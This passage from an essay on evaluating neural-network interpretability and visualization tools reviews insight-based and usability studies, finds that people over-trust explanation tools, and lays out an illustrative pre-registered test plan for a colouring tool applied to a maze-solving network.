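A tool can also fail a test at one level because of a fault at another. Trim planned to rewrite his colouring tools, partly to avoid lag. If testers gave up on a laggy tool, nobody would learn whether colouring by activation is a good idea. Because of this risk, Munzner recommends informal usability studies before any serious experiment, but she doesn't count them as validation. She also treats adoption as a weak signal, since many good tools never catch on and some bad ones do. The researcher Davis interviewed worried that colleagues might be reluctant to try new tools.

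To test the choice of data, Munzner prefers field studies, in which the intended users work with the finished tool on their own problems for some time. In one example, engineers at a large web-hosting company used a tool called LiveRAC to explore data about the systems they managed. It is more common, and takes less effort, to have one expert try the tool and report what they found.

Both kinds of case study are less convincing for neural networks, because misreadings are harder to detect. An engineer who misreads a chart of server activity will probably notice when a server fails, but a researcher can misread a layer and write up the mistake without discovering it. An expert who is enthusiastic about a visualization may also have been misled by it.

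### Counting what people find

Lab studies usually measure how well people do a fixed task, but *The Value of Information Visualization* points out that people often explore data without a specific question. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, tried to measure discoveries directly. They gave each of 30 people with biology degrees one of five tools for viewing gene activity and one of three datasets. After a 15-minute tutorial, participants explored the data, saying aloud what they noticed, until they felt they would learn nothing more.

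Saraiya and colleagues counted every distinct observation as an insight. A biologist who knew the data rated each insight's value from 1 to 5. An observation such as "gene A is high in experiment B" received a 1 or 2, and one that created or tested a hypothesis received a 4 or 5. They also recorded how long each insight took, whether the participant had been looking for it, and whether it was correct.

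Users of the commercial tool Spotfire reported the most insights. Users of another tool, HCE, reported the fewest overall, but they did best on the data about viral infections and made five discoveries there that they hadn't been looking for. Only two people used each tool with each dataset, so these rankings are rough. Still, a different tool could easily have ranked first in a study with only one dataset.

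HCE was also the only tool whose users reported false insights. They may have read the colour scale backwards or misunderstood how the program reorders rows and columns. A plain count of insights would have credited HCE for these mistakes.

Participants also estimated every 10 to 15 minutes how much of the possible insight they had gained. Estimates for Spotfire and GeneSpring, the two largest tools, kept rising after people had stopped reporting anything new. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that people were becoming more confident they hadn't missed much. Whatever the reason, people's sense that they are still learning is a poor guide to when to stop exploring.

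The method requires someone who can tell a correct insight from a false one, and nobody can do that for an unexplored layer. A team could instead count the observations that pass a later test. Suppose one tool leads to 20 observations, of which four pass, and another leads to eight, of which six pass. The first tool leads to more observations, but the second leads to more that pass and to only two false leads instead of 16.

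The team would also have to define "insight" in advance. Ottley and a coauthor reviewed the literature and found no single definition. Some researchers mean a correlation, others a hypothesis or an "aha" moment. In *What Do We Mean When We Say "Insight"?*, Battle and Ottley (2024) propose that an insight links something found in the data to what the user already knows about the subject. By that definition, noticing that a group of positions is all blue isn't an insight until the user connects the color to something they know about the positions, such as that they are dead ends.

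*Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* (Meyer and Dykes, 2019) covers projects in which researchers design a tool with experts who have a real problem. Meyer and Dykes think that what a team learns this way is inevitably subjective. They ask whether the project was informed by existing knowledge, reflexive about the researchers' own influence, abundant in evidence and perspectives, plausible, resonant with other people's concerns, and transparent, rather than whether someone else could reproduce it. They don't expect any single project to meet all six criteria. In *Insights From Experiments With Rigor in an EvoBio Design Study*, Rogers, Patton and colleagues tried out methods for three of them (abundant, reflexive and transparent) while designing visualizations for evolutionary biology.

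Meyer and Dykes hold that there are many realities, which depend on the observer. That may be a reasonable way to study how a tool fits into a laboratory, but it doesn't suit a claim that is true or false regardless of the observer, such as the claim that 11 channels affect where a mouse goes.

Their practical advice is useful either way. They recommend that researchers keep a diary of their expectations, hunches and surprises, and have a "critical friend" who listens to an interpretation and offers others. Both would suit a tool like the hyperbrush, since the picture depends so much on the person using it.

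### Ratings of usability, workload and trust

Many evaluations only ask people what they thought of the tool. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a program that animates the training of a small network. Pulses show activations moving forward and errors moving back, and each weight changes when the error pulse arrives. In the study, 31 graduate students in computer science and data science explored NeuroViz and six established tools for five to seven minutes each, without set tasks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

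The usability score combines ten ratings into a number from 0 to 100, and a score above 68 is better than average. Workload is the average of the ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Trust is the average of five ratings, including how predictable the tool seems and how confident people are in its results.

| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
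|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz had the best average on all three measures, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground wasn't significant on any of them. Sharma and Rawassizadeh report a significant advantage over four tools on usability, none on workload and only Netron on trust. They corrected for six comparisons twice, multiplying every p-value by six and dividing the 0.05 threshold by six, when either step would have been enough. With a single correction, NeuroViz has a significant advantage over five tools on usability and the same five on workload, while the result for trust doesn't change.

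The comparison also favours NeuroViz because three of the other tools have different purposes. Netron displays a network's structure but not its training, and two others explain how a trained language model processes text. TensorFlow Playground is the closest to NeuroViz in purpose, and 12 participants named it the most effective tool, while 10 named NeuroViz.

More importantly, nobody tested whether the students had learned anything. About 90% of them described their experience with machine learning as intermediate or advanced, and all had already studied how networks train. One thought that a newcomer "wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on". If a bug made the weights in the animation move in the wrong direction, the pulses would look just as smooth, and the ratings might well be the same. A better test would be to show people a weight and an error signal and ask which way the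 weight will move. Sharma and Rawassizadeh do plan a longer study of learning outcomes.

Data scientists can also trust such tools too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied two popular ones. One builds models whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, typically one per input, so that users can inspect each curve. The other, SHAP, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, watched 11 try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to over-trust the tools (reported in Jude's 2020 summary of the study) and also misunderstood what the tools were for.

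Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The proposed explanation is bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

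A low workload score is hard to interpret. People may find a task easy because the tool explains the model well, or because they use it as an excuse to stop thinking. Only a measure of accuracy can distinguish the two. Trust scores need a similar check. The team could mix in some maps from a randomized network without telling participants. If people trust those maps just as much, a high trust score isn't evidence that the tool is trustworthy.

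### Judging a tool by what it helps people find or fix

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability work by its results outside the field. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. For similar reasons, Orgad and colleagues propose judging work by the decisions it enables outside the field.

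People are less likely to imagine a practical result than a pattern. Suppose a coloured map leads somebody to suspect that the mouse gets lost when the cheese is at the bottom left, and training on more such mazes fixes the problem. The tool has then helped, regardless of how the map looks. But the person might have noticed the same fault by watching the mouse. A fair test would give a second group the same number of hours without the tool and compare how many real faults each group finds.

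The usual objection is that good basic research would fail this test at first. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues inspected neurons in recurrent networks by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that this kind of work found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Finding them didn't fix anything, but it showed that interpretable structure can arise without anyone training for it. Similarly, sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding research from the 1990s, when there was no way to measure that research's usefulness for language models.

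This is a good argument against demanding quick results, but it doesn't justify exempting exploratory work from tests altogether. We remember Karpathy's neurons because they turned out to matter, and we have forgotten most of the basic research that led nowhere. A young project could reasonably adopt an intermediate standard. Its tool wouldn't have to help fix anything yet, but it should lead to at least one claim about the network that holds up in an experiment and that a simpler display wouldn't have suggested just as well.

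### A plan for the colouring tool

A team could apply that standard to the hyperbrush, the colouring tool that Trim built for the maze network, as in the following example. The numbers of mazes, hours and claims and all the results are illustrative.

Before anyone explores with the tool, the team checks that it can show something already known. If people can't find the cheese when the 11 cheese channels have a fixed colouring, the team repairs the tool before continuing with the plan.

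A program generates the mazes, so the team can make as many as it needs. The team sets aside 100 for exploring and locks away 200 for measurements and 100 for the people in the prediction task. The locked mazes protect against patterns that exist only in the mazes used for exploring. If most of the dead ends in those mazes were on the left, blue might seem to mark dead ends when it actually marks the left side, and the locked mazes would reveal the mistake. They don't protect against patterns that the colouring method creates, because those would appear in all 400 mazes.

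Once the team has looked at the locked mazes and adjusted the colours, those mazes become part of the exploratory data, and the next test needs new ones. Even with new mazes, each retry is another chance of a false alarm.

During exploration, the software saves every view, including the maze, the layer, each brush stroke and the resulting image. The user writes one sentence before painting about what they expect and another afterwards about what they see. If one view in 50 looks meaningful by chance, someone who tries 60 views has a 70% chance of seeing at least one, and a reader who sees only that picture can't know about the other 59.

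Explainable Intelligent Systems observes that feature visualization has no culture of pre-registration, and accepts exploratory analyses as long as researchers label them as exploratory. If the team logs every view it makes, it can publish its best picture as "view 47 of 60". A critical friend can also read the log and write down a rival explanation for each pattern the team wants to pursue.

### Claims that could turn out false

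When exploration ends, the team writes down at most three claims and the results that would count against them, then publishes the document before unlocking any mazes. An example of such a claim is Trim's "melt fill" idea, that the network discards dead ends as it processes the maze.

| Claim | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The coloured maps lose the dead ends between an early layer and the layer with channel 55 | The accuracy of guessing from colour whether a position is in a dead end falls by at least 15 points | A smaller fall, or an equally large one in any of 19 randomized networks |
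| The mouse's move depends on dead ends in the early layer but no longer in the later one | Replacing a dead end's activations with those of an open corridor changes the move in at least 20% of mazes in the early layer and at most 5% in the later one | The later replacement changes the move as often as the early one |
| The map helps people predict the mouse | People are right at least 10 points more often than with a plain colouring | A confidence interval that lies entirely below 10 points |

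For the first claim, a program learns from the exploration mazes which colours go with dead ends, then guesses whether positions in 200 new mazes are in dead ends. Half of the positions are. Somebody who has never seen the trained network's maps should do the painting. They get all 20 networks in random order under code names and spend 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total. If accuracy falls most in the trained network, p = 1/20 = 0.05.

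The randomized networks matter because later layers usually have a coarser grid, so dead ends could blur in them even if the network had learned nothing about mazes.

The team also applies the automatic PCA colouring from the lineup to both layers of the trained network. If accuracy falls just as far with this colouring, the claim may still be true, but the team could have found it without the hyperbrush.

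Even a large fall would only show that the colours no longer marked the dead ends. Trim's maps also seemed to stop showing the cheese, although channel 55 still tracked it. So the team trains a probe on all 128 channels of the later layer. If the probe can still pick out dead ends easily, the layer still contains the information and the picture doesn't show it.

The second claim is about the network itself, so the team tests it regardless of the first claim's result. The replacements in the two layers should be about equally large relative to the usual differences between positions in each layer. If neither replacement changes the mouse's move, the result doesn't support the claim, because the dead ends may never have mattered.

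### How many people the prediction task needs

Three groups study example mazes, as in the prediction task sketched earlier for this network. One group has no map, one has the plain PCA colouring and one has the hyperbrush colouring. The program can apply the hyperbrush to new mazes by reusing the saved brush strokes. Everyone then predicts the mouse's turn in 20 new mazes.

The main comparison is between the two coloured maps. If people are right 60% of the time with one map and 70% with the other, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

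n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to a power of 80%. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 353. Telling 65% from 60% would take about 1,470, so the team should decide early how small a difference is worth paying for.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers, the team has to multiply the total number of answers by

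1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar one person's answers are to each other. If ρ is 0, the answers are independent. The number of people needed per group is then:

| Answers per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 | 353 |
| 20 | 18 | 35 | 52 |
| 50 | 8 | 25 | 42 |

If each person gives 20 answers and ρ = 0.1, the team needs 52 people per group, or 156 in total. Asking each person for 50 answers instead reduces each group by only ten people. Each group would need at least 36 people no matter how many answers each person gave. A small pilot can provide a rough estimate of ρ.

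Showing both maps to the same people would reduce the number of people needed, but what they learned from the first map would help them with the second. Answers can also cluster by maze because some mazes are easy for everybody, so the team should spread the questions over all 100 mazes reserved for this task and ask every group the same questions.

### When to stop, and what a null result would teach

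Exploration ends after 20 hours or three written claims, whichever comes first. It shouldn't end when the user feels finished, given how long the biologists kept feeling they were learning.

The team next runs the tests that need only a computer and one painter. If the trained network's accuracy doesn't fall further than the accuracy of every one of the 19 random networks, the team drops the first claim instead of repainting until it does. It also cancels the prediction task, since there would be little reason to pay 156 people to study a map that may not reflect training.

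If the task goes ahead, the team collects all the answers before analysing any. Checking the results five times along the way and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

A null result means something different in each test. If dead ends fade just as much in the random networks, the architecture probably causes the fading, and melting wouldn't be needed to explain what Trim saw. If replacing the dead ends in the later layer changes the mouse's move as often as replacing them in the early one, the network hasn't discarded them by that layer. Something else would then have to explain why editing the cheese channels steers the mouse less well than moving the cheese.

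In the prediction task, the planned sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 percentage points. If people are right 62% of the time with the hyperbrush and 60% with the plain colouring, the true difference probably lies between −5 and 9 points. The team can then rule out the 10-point gain it hoped for and recommend the plain colouring for this task. If the hyperbrush figure is 66% instead, the interval runs from −1 to 13 points. It includes both zero and the 10-point gain, so the team should report the result as inconclusive, not as a failure.

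The user may also make no claims in the 20 hours. With one user and one network, that would be weak evidence against the tool, though stronger if the log contains 200 views than if it contains five. The team could then give a second person 20 hours with a plain display of the channels. If that person makes a claim that passes the same tests, the network contained something that the first user didn't find with the hyperbrush.
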